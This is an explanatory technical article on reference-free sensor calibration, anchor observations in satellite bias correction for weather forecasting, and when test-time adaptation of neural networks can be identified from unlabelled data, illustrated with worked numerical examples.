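Suppose two thermometers in the same room always differ by 3 degrees. The higher reading may be 3 degrees too high, the lower one may be 3 degrees too low, or each may be off by 1.5 degrees in opposite directions. Taking more readings won't show which is true, because the readings would be the same in each case. Similarly, a person whose eyes and hands disagree about where an object is can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong.

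The problem is general. Let sensor j have gain aⱼ and offset cⱼ, so that apart from noise it reads aⱼ·x + cⱼ. Now choose any number e except zero, and any number f, and define

x′ = e·x + f,  aⱼ′ = aⱼ/e,  cⱼ′ = cⱼ − aⱼ·f/e

Multiplying out aⱼ′·x′ + cⱼ′ gives aⱼ·x + cⱼ again, so all the data stay the same if we stretch and shift the true value and adjust every gain and offset to match.

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a change of this kind, with e = 1.8 and f = 32. A perfect Celsius thermometer has a gain of 1 and an offset of 0. If we take the Fahrenheit value as the true temperature, the same thermometer has a gain of 0.56 and an offset of −17.8, and both descriptions fit its readings exactly.

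Comparing sensors with each other can still remove most of the unknowns. Ten sensors in the same air have ten unknown gains and ten unknown offsets. If the air varies enough, comparing their readings can determine everything except one scale and one zero point common to all ten.

### What blind calibration recovers

Engineers can estimate sensors' errors from everyday readings without a reference, a method called blind calibration. The sensors need not all measure the same value, but the true values must follow a known pattern. Mathematically, they must lie in a known subspace.

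For example, three thermometers might hang along a corridor whose temperature always changes evenly from one end to the other, so the true middle temperature is the average of the two end temperatures. If the true temperatures are 10, 20 and 30 degrees and the middle thermometer has a gain of 1.1, the readings are 10, 22 and 30, and the middle reading is too high to be the average. With enough readings at different temperatures, only one set of relative gains makes the corrected middle value the average every time. But doubling all three corrected values would preserve this relationship too, so the readings determine the gains only up to a common factor.

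Offsets are harder to recover. Errors of 1, 2 and 3 degrees along the corridor also change evenly, so they look just like a real temperature difference. Rajan, van Schaijk and colleagues note in *Reference-free Calibration in Sensor Networks* (2018) that blind calibration without a reference loses the offset information completely.

Engineers can recover the other sensors' gains and offsets if they assume that all the sensors sample the same air and that one of them is right. Rajan and colleagues tried this with five carbon dioxide sensors that spent a working week together in an office. They checked the results against one of the five, which a laboratory had calibrated. The table shows how far the corrected readings were from that sensor's.

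| What the calibration assumed | Mean absolute error (ppm) |
|---|---|
| The laboratory-calibrated sensor is right | 20 to 24 for the other four |
| The least accurate sensor is right | 527 |
| Only that the signals share a known pattern | 544 |
| The sensors are right on average | 42 to 46 |

With the least accurate sensor as the reference, the readings in the empty office at night settled near 1,000 ppm. Outdoor air, which fills an empty office overnight, contains about 410 ppm. Almost all of this error was a constant offset, and without it the result was only slightly worse than with the good reference. The network had become consistent but was wrong by the same amount everywhere. Comparing the five sensors with one another could not have revealed this, but knowing the outdoor level would have been enough.

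The last row of the table comes from the method Rajan and colleagues propose. It requires the mean offset correction to be 0 and the mean gain correction to be 1. They say it suits large networks in which good sensors outnumber bad ones, as they did in this office.

*On the choice of reference in offset calibration* (Rajan, 2022) shows that using one sensor as the reference passes its offset to the whole network, while using the average of all the sensors passes on their average offset. If the sensors are equally noisy, using the average also halves the variance of the estimated offsets. Suppose the offsets of 25 sensors vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. A sensor picked at random will typically be wrong by about 3 degrees, but the average offset has a standard deviation of only 0.6 degrees. But if a manufacturing fault makes the whole batch read 3 degrees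 high, the average will also be 3 degrees high, however many sensors there are.

### Fixing one sensor as the anchor

Gains and offsets can also vary with the weather, which calls for a more flexible model. Aytin, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Conjugate Aggregation*, use neural networks to estimate each sensor's gain, offset and noise from conditions such as temperature and humidity. Another output is a rough expectation of the true value under those conditions. The method then corrects each reading and combines them all with that expectation, giving each sensor a weight of

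gain² / noise variance

Suppose one sensor has a gain of 1, no offset and a noise variance of 1, and it reads 12. Another has a gain of 2, an offset of 3 and a noise variance of 4, and it reads 29. The corrected value of the second reading is (29 − 3)/2 = 13. Both sensors have a weight of 1, so the combined estimate is 12.5 if we ignore the rough expectation.

Training adjusts the networks to make the observed readings as probable as possible, without using any true values. Aytin and colleagues ran into the stretch-and-shift problem when they left every gain and offset free. The fit to new readings kept improving during training while the estimates of the true value got worse. They solved this by choosing one sensor as an anchor and fixing its gain at 1 and its offset at 0. The fit and the estimates then improved together.

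The researchers tested the method on three datasets and used true or reference values only to score the results. The synthetic dataset simulated three sensors with different gains, offsets and noise. SensEURCity contained readings from two types of particle sensor in Antwerp, and CAIRSENSE contained readings from three particle sensors of the same type placed side by side. To measure how much the bias correction contributed, they also ran a version that estimated the sensors' noise but not their gains or offsets.

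| Dataset | RMSE of full method | RMSE without bias modelling | RMSE of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.75 | 3.21 (83% higher) | 5.02 |
| SensEURCity | 5.45 | 9.73 (78% higher) | 7.21 |
| CAIRSENSE | 2.57 | 2.45 (5% lower) | 2.60 |

Modelling the bias helped a lot when the sensors had different biases. On CAIRSENSE, the sensors already agreed closely, so the method had little to correct, and estimating the extra quantities made the result slightly worse.

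### What if the anchor is biased?

Aytin and colleagues repeated the tests with each sensor in turn as the anchor. On the synthetic data, the RMSE was 1.8 with the best sensor, 3.0 with the middle one and 10.3 with the worst, whose gain was 1.4. On the Antwerp data, it was 5.7 with one sensor and 10.2 with the other. The choice hardly mattered on CAIRSENSE, where the RMSE ranged from 2.5 to 2.7.

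The method can still help when the anchor is bad. It improved on the worst synthetic sensor's unprocessed RMSE of 12.0, but the mean absolute error, which gives less weight to occasional large errors, fell only from 10.3 to 9.9. This suggests that the other sensors helped remove noise and outliers while most of the anchor's bias remained, as one would expect if the method treats that bias as the truth.

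In all three datasets, the anchor in the main tests was the sensor whose raw readings were closest to the reference. Someone without a reference has to choose the anchor another way, perhaps from the manufacturer's specifications or an earlier laboratory check. That brings in outside information about the true value, though much less than weeks of co-location would. The main results therefore show how well the method works when the anchor is well chosen.

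The method's own error margins offer limited protection. Ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 89% of the time on the synthetic data but only 81% on CAIRSENSE. Aytin and colleagues warn that a wrong but internally consistent model can appear to have the right coverage when it is checked against its own samples. They propose also comparing the estimates with each sensor's corrected readings. This can expose some faults, but the corrections still depend on the anchor.

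### Correcting satellites against a forecast

Weather centres calibrate sensors partly against their own forecasts. They work in a repeating cycle called data assimilation. A short forecast, the background, gives a first estimate of the atmosphere's present state. Software combines it with new observations to produce a better estimate, the analysis, from which the next forecast starts.

Satellites supply the most influential observations. They measure radiance, the infrared or microwave radiation that reaches them from deep layers of the atmosphere. Their readings often have significant biases, which may come from the instrument or from the formulas that relate radiance to temperature and humidity. Most satellites have no reference instrument flying beside them.

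Many centres therefore use variational bias correction, which estimates the satellite's bias and the state of the atmosphere together. Fowler, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of the timing of anchor observations*, set out the mathematics. For a single temperature x and a single satellite bias β, the method finds the values that minimise

(x − x_b)²/B + (β − β_b)²/B_β + (y₁ − x)²/R₁ + (y₂ − x − β)²/R₂

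Here x_b is the background temperature and β_b is the bias estimate from the previous cycle. y₁ is an observation that the system treats as unbiased, and y₂ is the satellite reading. Each term is divided by the variance of the corresponding error, so more precise information gets more weight.

The satellite's term depends only on the sum x + β. A reading of 23 fits a temperature of 20 with a bias of 3 just as well as a temperature of 22 with a bias of 1. Only the other terms can separate the temperature from the bias, so an error in the background can end up in the estimate of the satellite's bias.

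In practice β is a formula with several coefficients, which can allow for the instrument's scan angle or the type of air below. The coefficients carry over from one cycle to the next and change gradually, so the correction can follow slow drift. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, introduced the method in its global model in March 2016. *The effect of NWP model bias on radiance bias correction schemes* (Eyre, 2017) reports that the method reduced the error of a standard 24-hour pressure forecast by 7.1% in the northern hemisphere and 5.9% in the southern. The Met Office measured that error against its own analyses, which contain some of the forecast model's bias.

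Meteorologists call any observation that the system leaves uncorrected an "anchor". The most important anchors are weather balloons and radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. Both can have small biases.

### How the model's bias enters the correction

Eyre used a model with one variable to show what happens when the forecast is biased. Each analysis is a weighted average of the background, the anchors and the corrected satellite readings. The anchors have weight w₁, the satellites have weight w₂, and the background has the rest. Between analyses, the forecast drifts towards the model's own preferred state, which is wrong by an amount b_m. If it covers a fraction α of the distance in each cycle, then

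background bias = (1 − α) × analysis bias + α × b_m

Suppose the system corrects the satellites so that they agree with the background on average. They then have the same bias as the background. The anchors have none, so

analysis bias = (1 − w₁) × background bias

Putting this into the previous equation, and writing γ for α/(1 − α), gives the level at which the biases settle:

background bias / b_m = γ / (γ + w₁)

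analysis bias / b_m = γ(1 − w₁) / (γ + w₁)

The satellites' weight w₂ does not appear in either formula. Once the system has corrected the satellites to match the background, they do not reduce the model's average error, no matter how many the system uses. They can still track how the weather changes from day to day.

Variational correction makes the satellites agree with the analysis instead. The analysis is closer to the anchors, so the result is a little better:

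background bias / b_m = γ(1 − w₂) / (γ(1 − w₂) + w₁)

analysis bias / b_m = γ(1 − w₁ − w₂) / (γ(1 − w₂) + w₁)

Eyre chose γ = 0.1 and w₁ = w₂ = 0.2 to represent the Met Office's global system. The table shows the share of the model's bias that remains with those weights, and what the formulas give when weight moves between anchors and satellites.

| Weight on anchors | Weight on corrected satellites | Corrected against background: background, analysis | Variational correction: background, analysis |
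|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.20, 0.12 | 0.20, 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33, 0.27 | 0.29, 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.41, 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the model's preferred state is 1 degree too warm, the Met Office's settings leave the background about 0.3 degrees too warm under either scheme. This error is larger than Eyre had expected, and he adds that it will vary a good deal with height, place and the quantity concerned.

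The top row also describes a system that uses unbiased satellites without correcting them, with half of the 0.4 on satellites. Correcting these satellites against the background would raise the background's share of the model bias from 0.20 to 0.33. With no anchors at all, the forecast ends up with the model's full bias, and every satellite appears to agree with the forecast.

Correcting more observations in this way strengthens the model's own bias, because it leaves less weight for the anchors. If the model had no bias, the procedure would work perfectly, and a centre could monitor a new satellite against the background, subtract the average difference and then start using it. Eyre's results are a reason to maintain anchors as the number of satellites grows. Centres still have reason to correct satellites, because their raw biases can do more harm. Eyre also advises caution with satellite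 readings that depend on clouds or the land surface, which forecast models often represent poorly.

### When should the anchors measure?

Francis, Fowler and colleagues (2023), in *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction*, found that anchors work best when they measure the same quantities as the satellites, and that they cannot help if the model's bias where they measure differs from its bias where the satellites measure. Satellite corrections are therefore likely to contain more of the model's bias in regions with few anchors.

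Fowler and colleagues extended this work to observations made at different times. Modern systems fit a forecast to all the observations in a window of several hours. If the model is biased, its error grows through the window, so later observations are compared with a more biased forecast.

Suppose a model warms 0.1 degrees an hour too fast over a 12-hour window. A perfectly accurate anchor measures the temperature at hour 6, and an accurate satellite measures it at hour 12. The system fits the forecast to the anchor, so the forecast is right at hour 6 but 0.6 degrees too warm at hour 12. The satellite then appears to read 0.6 degrees too low. No anchor measures late enough to reveal the forecast's error, so the system adds part of the discrepancy to the satellite's correction.

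If the two observations swap times, the forecast is right at hour 12 and 0.6 degrees too cold at hour 6, so the satellite now appears to read 0.6 degrees too high. A warm background causes an error of the opposite sign, so the two partly cancel. Fowler and colleagues show that the correction can be less biased when moderately precise anchors come at the end of the window, after the satellite observations, than when both come at the same time.

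Late anchors best protect the satellite correction, but they can make the estimate of the starting state less accurate. To match an anchor at hour 12, the system must start the forecast 1.2 degrees too cold, compared with 0.6 degrees for an anchor at hour 6.

To see which effect matters more over repeated cycles, Fowler and colleagues ran experiments with a simple model of the atmosphere made of 40 linked equations. They gave the forecast model a large bias and the simulated satellites an offset of 0.5. When the anchors were less precise than the satellites and came earlier, the average error in the estimated offset passed −0.5 by the third cycle, so the scheme was, on average, adjusting the satellite readings in the wrong direction. A single cycle would have favoured this arrangement, but the bad corrections accumulated and it gave the most biased starting states. When the anchors were more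 precise than the satellites, placing them earlier still gave the worst satellite corrections but the least biased starting states.

The experiments were much simpler than a working forecast system, and both kinds of sensor observed every variable directly. Fowler and colleagues report that further tests with partial and indirect observations supported the same conclusions about the satellite correction. The method may be most immediately useful for reconstructing past weather. Radio occultation became common only in 2006, so for earlier years researchers could choose windows that put the available balloon measurements near the end.

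The same experiments suggest that a common way of valuing observations underrates anchors. Weather centres often estimate how much each observation reduced the error of the next forecast. The satellites sometimes contributed more than the anchors by this estimate, but halving the number of anchors always did more harm than halving the number of satellite observations. The estimate covers only a single cycle, so it doesn't include the anchors' cumulative effect on the satellite corrections.

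### Correcting the model instead

If a biased model spoils the satellite correction, researchers can try to correct the model. They often do this by averaging the increments, the changes that each analysis makes to the forecast. If observations repeatedly lower the forecast temperature, the model is probably too warm. Some researchers now train neural networks to predict the increments from the state of the atmosphere.

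Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, shows that the increments combine the model's bias with that of the observations. In a simple example using Bach's equations, a perfect model predicts that any departure from normal temperature shrinks by 10% each cycle. Its only sensor reads 1 degree too high, and each analysis moves the forecast halfway towards the reading. The forecast settles at 0.82 degrees too warm, and the average increment is 0.09 degrees upwards. A researcher who trusts the sensor will conclude that the model is too cold and add 0.09 degrees per cycle. The forecast error then rises to 0.98 degrees, and repeating the correction moves it towards 1 degree, where the forecast agrees with the sensor and has the same error.

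Bach proves that if the observations are unbiased and the system is linear, repeating the correction removes all the constant bias detectable from the observations. Some bias may remain in quantities that no instrument observes. If its only effect is to shift those quantities by a constant amount, no method can detect it from the observations alone. In a nonlinear system, the effect of a shift usually depends on the system's current state, such as the weather in the atmosphere, which can make some of this hidden bias detectable.

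A system can estimate both biases at once if it has good prior information about each. Some centres are moving towards this, but Fowler and colleagues expect them to still need anchors.

### Forecasting directly from raw observations

Another way to avoid the physical model's bias is to do without the model. In *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations*, McNally, Lessig and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on raw satellite readings and measurements from weather stations. It learned to predict the observations of the next 12 hours from those of the previous 12. This prototype used the station measurements only as targets, so it had to forecast surface temperature and wind from satellite readings alone.

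In the centre's later system, GraphDOP, encoders turn irregular observations into an internal description of the atmosphere, a processor moves that description forward in time, and decoders turn it into the readings that particular instruments would give. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) compares the decoders to the formulas that a traditional system uses to relate temperature and humidity to radiance.

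This design can handle a constant bias without a separate correction. Laloyaux and colleagues rescale their data before training, which removes a fixed offset. Even without rescaling, the decoder could learn to predict high readings for a channel that always reads high. The scale and zero point of the internal description do not matter, because the model forecasts readings.

For surface weather, the station measurements serve as the reference, so the network learns their biases too. Stations are also very sparse over the oceans, where the network has to apply relationships it learned elsewhere.

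A changing bias is a bigger problem. *GraphDOP* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, acknowledges that observations contain systematic errors that may change over time. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that forecasts based only on observations could be vulnerable to interruptions, calibration changes and upgrades in the observing network. If a satellite channel shifts after training, the network has the same problem as the model whose thermometer a technician repaired. A network that had seen such shifts during training might learn to compare overlapping instruments and rely less on one that disagrees with the rest, but this would not help if all of them shifted together.

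The published tests give some evidence of how these networks use their inputs. McNally and colleagues' network predicted plausible daytime cloud images of the western hemisphere from observations made while that hemisphere was dark. The visible-light images it received were almost entirely black there and contained scattered calibration anomalies, so the network must have drawn on other instruments. It also inferred realistic winds over Europe during a storm without receiving any wind measurements. Both are single examples of 12-hour forecasts, and the study did not test what happens when an instrument's bias changes.

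Laloyaux and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each input would alter a forecast. For the temperature on Kerguelen, a remote island in the Southern Ocean, the most influential microwave readings lay to the west, where the island's weather usually comes from. For the pressure over Ireland during a storm in November 2022, the influential readings lay near the storm, and further west for longer forecasts. The network was evidently using physically relevant observations, but bias in those observations can still make a forecast less accurate.

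The same calculation could give a first estimate of the damage from a bias, by adding up the effects of a small shift in every reading from one instrument. A fuller test would shift that instrument's readings by a known amount after training and score the forecasts against stations the network had never seen. Giving the same altered readings to a traditional system would show whether variational correction works better. These tests are becoming more relevant as the method develops. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes the centre's progress with forecasts several days ahead, and *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) cites AIFS-DOP, a newer system from June 2026 that also makes such forecasts from observations alone.

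## Can a deployed model adapt to a changed sensor without labels?

When a satellite channel shifts, forecasters can compare the next forecast with what weather stations measure 12 hours later, but for many deployed models, the correct answers never become available. If someone replaces the lens on a factory camera, for example, nobody labels the new pictures, so engineers cannot fine-tune the model on them. Test-time adaptation instead updates the model using the unlabelled inputs.

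If a thermometer's readings averaged 20 degrees during training and now average 23, a program can adapt by subtracting 3 from each new reading. This correction is right if the thermometer has developed an offset and wrong if the room has become warmer.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. For each of the network's internal signals, or channels, such a layer subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training data and stay fixed. The simplest form of test-time adaptation replaces them with values computed from a batch of new inputs.

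Suppose a sensor change turns each value u in a channel into a·u + c, with a positive. The channel's mean m becomes a·m + c, and its standard deviation s becomes a·s. After recomputing both, the layer outputs

(a·u + c − a·m − c) / (a·s) = (u − m) / s

which is what it produced before the change. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) likewise notes that adjusting a channel's scale and shift can exactly cancel a change confined to its mean and variance. The method therefore assumes that the sensor change only shifts and stretches each channel, and that the mix of things in front of the sensor stays the same.

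*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) tested this on ImageNet-C, which contains 50,000 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. A standard network, ResNet-50, classified 39.2% of the images correctly without adaptation. Accuracy rose to 50.7% with statistics from all the images that shared a corruption, and to 48.6% with statistics from only eight images at a time.

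A few images give unreliable statistics, so for small batches the researchers blended the old and new values:

mean used = (N × stored mean + n × new mean) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of new inputs, and N is the number of inputs the stored mean counts as. If N is 16 and eight new thermometer readings average 23, the blended mean is 21. Without blending, ResNet-50 needed about eight images before adaptation did better than leaving the network unchanged.

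The benefit disappeared for networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and the largest of them got slightly worse. Newer image models often have no batch normalisation layers to adapt, but a similar correction can still help them. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) averages the features that a vision transformer computes just before its final decision, then subtracts that average from each new image's features. After 64 images, this raised one model's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%. The mathematical justification assumes that all classes are equally common, but adapting to images of a single class still improved accuracy on the other 999.

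### Making predictions more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a step that uses the model's own confidence. A classifier assigns a probability p to each class, and entropy measures how undecided it is:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Tent adapts a network by lowering the entropy of its predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has 0.47. For each batch, Tent recomputes the normalisation statistics and makes its predictions. It then adjusts every channel's learned scale and shift in the direction that lowers the average entropy, and the new values apply from the next batch onwards. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. The whole batch shares one adjustment because a network adapting to a single image could lower the entropy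 just by assigning more probability to its first prediction.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions were more often right, even on corrupted images. Tent's error rate on ImageNet-C was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the statistics alone.

*A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (Corrales and Ríos Insua, 2026) explains that lowering entropy assumes that few inputs fall near the boundary between classes and that the model already fits well. For example, suppose a sensor on a packing line reads about 2 for ripe fruit and −2 for unripe fruit, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the model calls anything above 0 ripe. If the sensor develops an offset of 1, the groups move to 3 and −1, and many unripe fruits now read close to 0, where the model is unsure. Moving the threshold up to the gap between the groups, near 1, makes the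 predictions more confident and more accurate.

With an offset of 4, the groups are at 6 and 2. The model calls nearly every fruit ripe with high confidence, so almost no uncertainty is left to reduce. Tent failed in this general way when Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. Adaptation raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Even a low final entropy is a poor indicator of accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, a later method related to Tent, five times on the same blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were almost equal, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%. The researchers propose adapting several copies of the normalisation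 parameters and combining their predictions, which improved accuracy by 1 to 4% in difficult settings.

### When two situations look the same

Suppose a technician rewires the fruit sensor backwards, so that every reading changes sign. If half the fruit is ripe, the readings still form one group around 2 and another around −2. The model should now reverse its decisions, but it cannot detect the change from the readings alone.

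Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove a general limit for such cases. They consider a selector, a program that uses unlabelled evidence to choose from a fixed list of updates, including leaving the model unchanged. If two situations are equally likely and produce the same evidence, but each has a different best update, any selector will choose wrongly at least half the time on average.

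Because the evidence is the same, the selector must choose each update with the same probability in both situations. If it chooses the best update for one situation with probability p, it can choose the best update for the other with probability at most 1 − p. Its average probability of choosing the best update is therefore at most one half. A larger selector or more unlabelled data would not change this.

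In Jhawar and Wang's numerical example, the unlabelled inputs have the same distribution in both situations:

| | Error if left alone | Error if adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 56.25% | 25% |
| Situation B | 21% | 52.75% |

A wrong choice loses at least 31.25 percentage points, so any selector loses at least 15.6 points on average. This minimum loss shrinks gradually as the evidence becomes easier to tell apart. The total variation distance between the two evidence distributions runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.2, a selector is still wrong at least 40% of the time.

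Jhawar and Wang acknowledge that the underlying argument is older. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied learners that have labelled training data but only unlabelled data from the new setting. They analysed a popular correction that gives more weight to training examples resembling the new inputs. They showed that this reweighting can greatly improve results on one task and badly damage them on another, even when the two tasks look identical to the learner. Assuming that the same input always has the same distribution of labels does not rule this out. Jhawar and Wang apply similar reasoning to the choice between updates, including the choice not to adapt.

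### How large must a shift be?

Adapting can also do harm when the engineer has correctly identified the change, because a small batch gives a poor estimate of it. Jhawar and Wang analyse this with a model like the fruit sorter. Two equally common classes are centred at μ and −μ, each with standard deviation σ, and the sensor adds an unknown offset δ. The engineer can leave the threshold at 0 or move it to the mean of n new readings.

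A small error t in the position of the threshold raises the error rate by roughly k·t², where k is a constant. Leaving the threshold alone therefore costs k·δ². Moving it removes the offset but introduces the sampling error of the mean. Single readings have a variance of μ² + σ², because they differ both between and within classes, so the mean of n readings has a variance of (μ² + σ²)/n. The average cost of moving the threshold is k times that variance. The two costs are equal at

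critical shift ≈ √(μ² + σ²) / √n

For the fruit sorter, with μ = 2, σ = 1 and n = 32, the critical shift is √5/√32, or 0.40. It is about 0.8 with 8 readings and 0.1 with 512. If the sensor has not changed, keeping the threshold fixed gives an error rate of 2.3%, and recentring raises it to about 3.1%. With an offset of 1, keeping the threshold fixed gives an error rate of 8.0%, while recentring still gives 3.1%.

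The formula assumes that the readings are independent. If all 32 readings come from one crate of ripe fruit, their mean is about 2 even with no sensor offset. Moving the threshold to that mean would make the model reject about half of the ripe fruit.

### A changed sensor or a changed population?

Larger batches do not help if the population has changed. When a fraction π of the fruit is ripe and the sensor has no offset, the mean reading is μ(2π − 1). With μ = 2, if ripe fruit rises from 50% to 75% of the supply, the mean becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1, just as it does when the sensor gains an offset of 1. The table gives the error rates from Jhawar and Wang's formulas, assuming enough readings to know the mean exactly.

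| Cause of the new mean | Threshold stays at 0 | Threshold moves to 1 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor offset of 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% | 1 |
| Ripe fruit rises to 75% | 2.3% | 11.9% | −0.27 |

When only the population has changed, the correction that repairs the sensor error makes the model's error rate about five times higher. The correction raises the threshold, but the best threshold falls slightly when ripe fruit becomes more common, because an ambiguous reading is then more likely to come from a ripe fruit.

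This example is less severe than the backwards sensor, because only the means match. A histogram of the readings would show two equal groups at −1 and 3 after the sensor change, but a small group at −2 and a large one at 2 after the population change. A program that used the whole histogram could tell which change had occurred. A real network has thousands of channels and less tidy groups, and recomputing normalisation statistics uses only each channel's mean and variance.

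Medical researchers distinguish the same two causes. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses "acquisition shift" for changes such as a new scanner and "prevalence shift" for a change in how common each class is. A hospital may have both at once if it buys a scanner and starts receiving sicker patients.

Paul (2026) gives a field example in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*. Paul trained three kinds of network on one collection of rice-leaf photographs and tested them on another. The three collections used differed in both photographic conditions and disease frequencies. Without adaptation, the average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.436. Recomputing the normalisation statistics lowered F1 by 0.119 for ResNet-50 and 0.060 for EfficientNet-B0, and raised it by 0.013 for MobileNetV2.

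The harm tended to be greater where the class proportions differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.62. We would expect this from the fruit example, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 18 combinations of network and collections, and Paul did not vary the class proportions while keeping the photographs otherwise alike.

### Choosing between updates on real images

*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three conditions that earlier methods may depend on: all the inputs have the same kind of distortion, they arrive in batches, and the classes remain equally common. Tests on small images commonly use batches of 200, but *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes depending on batch size as unrealistic once a model is in use.

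Jhawar and Wang tested how much a selector can learn from unlabelled images when these conditions vary. The selector could leave the network alone, recompute the normalisation statistics, or use Tent, DeYO or another method called ROID. They created 675 situations from CIFAR-100-C, a set of small corrupted images in 100 classes, by varying the corruption, its strength, the mix of classes and the order of the images. Leaving the network alone was best in 339 situations, ROID in 277, Tent in 34, DeYO in 25 and recomputing the statistics in none.

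In 270 matched pairs of situations, both situations contained the same images, but one presented them in random order and the other grouped related images together. The best update differed between the two in 157 pairs. A selector that summarises the whole set of images without regard to order cannot respond to this difference. A repeat of the test used 90 situations from DomainNet-126, where a network moves between photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. There the best update differed in 33 of 36 matched pairs.

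The next table shows each selector's regret, which is its error rate minus that of the best choice, in percentage points. The selectors had learned from other situations in which labels showed which update was best, but they received no labels from the new one.

| Selector | Regret on CIFAR-100-C | Regret on DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|
| Always leaves the network alone | 4.98 | 1.93 |
| Order-blind summaries | 1.25 | 1.93 |
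| Summaries that include order | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Unlabelled evidence was useful here despite the theorem, which applies only to situations that the selector cannot tell apart. Many real changes can be detected without labels. The choice was also unusually simple on DomainNet-126, since leaving the network unchanged was best in all 36 situations with grouped images and ROID was best in most of the others. A summary of 11 numbers describing changes over the sequence did as well as one with 2,990.

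Information about order did not help when Jhawar and Wang generated the situations at random instead of constructing matched pairs. An existing order-blind selector called MORPHEUS had a regret of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.34 for the selector that used order. None of these experiments compared a sensor change with a population change that had the same mean, so they do not show how often the two are confused in practice.

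### How quickly can a model recover?

Tent lowers entropy because it cannot measure its own error. In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, from May 2026, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) examine when such a substitute goal is good enough. They measure its alignment, α, which is how strongly a step that improves the substitute goal also reduces the true error. If the two goals never conflict, the number of batches needed to recover from a sudden change is roughly proportional to

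C / (B × α² × ε)

B is the batch size, and ε is the acceptable error above the lowest achievable with the substitute goal. C is 1 for independent inputs and grows when neighbouring inputs resemble each other. By this formula, halving the alignment makes recovery take four times as long. If the dependence between inputs falls by three quarters with each step along the sequence, C is 5, and a batch of 100 counts as only 20 independent inputs in the formula.

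When the two goals partly conflict, some error can remain no matter how long the model adapts. Zhou and colleagues prove that a simple method already recovers almost as fast as possible, so more sophisticated updates of the same kind can improve on it only slightly. Larger improvements require better feedback or further assumptions about the change.

The experiments fit the theory. Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each of three image collections, and the measured alignment was positive in each. When neighbouring images were strongly related, the alignment became negative and Tent's accuracy collapsed. But measuring alignment requires labels, so an engineer without labels cannot use it to check whether adaptation is safe.

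### What resolves the ambiguity?

Jhawar and Wang also prove that an update is safe if it is the best one in every situation that could have produced the evidence. Outside knowledge helps by ruling out some of those situations. If a technician replaced the fruit sensor at noon and the same deliveries continued all day, a sudden change in the mean almost certainly came from the sensor. With 1,000 independent readings before noon and 1,000 after, the standard error of the estimated offset is only 0.1.

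Knowing that the sensor changed is not quite enough to correct its readings, because the population may have changed too. If the new sensor adds an offset of 1 and the share of ripe fruit rises to 75% on the same day, the mean moves by 2, and subtracting 2 overcorrects by 1. But if engineers know that the sensor can only add an offset, they can compare the positions of the two groups in the histogram, because an offset moves both groups by the same amount whatever their proportions. They can also rule out backwards wiring.

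*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar test for medical scans. The program keeps a set of reference images from before the change. It estimates how common the disease is among the new images, then resamples the reference set to match. If the image features no longer differ between the two sets, the program attributes the change to prevalence. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, perhaps because of a new scanner.

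With 500 new images, the program correctly identified 85% of prevalence changes. It identified 89% of scanner changes with 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. When both changes occurred together, it correctly identified 85% of cases with 1,000 images. The researchers simulated these changes by resampling real scans. The program cannot distinguish a new scanner from a change in the kinds of patients, such as a higher proportion of women, because both alter the images.

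Labels provide more direct evidence, and Ben David and colleagues' negative results hold only when no labels from the new setting are available. *A theory of learning from different domains*, a separate paper by Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), studies how to combine a few such labels with a large labelled training set. Feedback can also come from tools, users or the environment, as Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*.

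A few well-chosen labels can be enough. In the fruit example, the old threshold of 0 and the proposed one of 1 disagree only about readings between 0 and 1. About 86% of the fruits in that range are unripe if the sensor has an offset of 1, but only about 5% are if ripe fruit has become more common instead. Engineers who cut open five of those fruits and go with the majority would choose the better threshold about 98% of the time or more.

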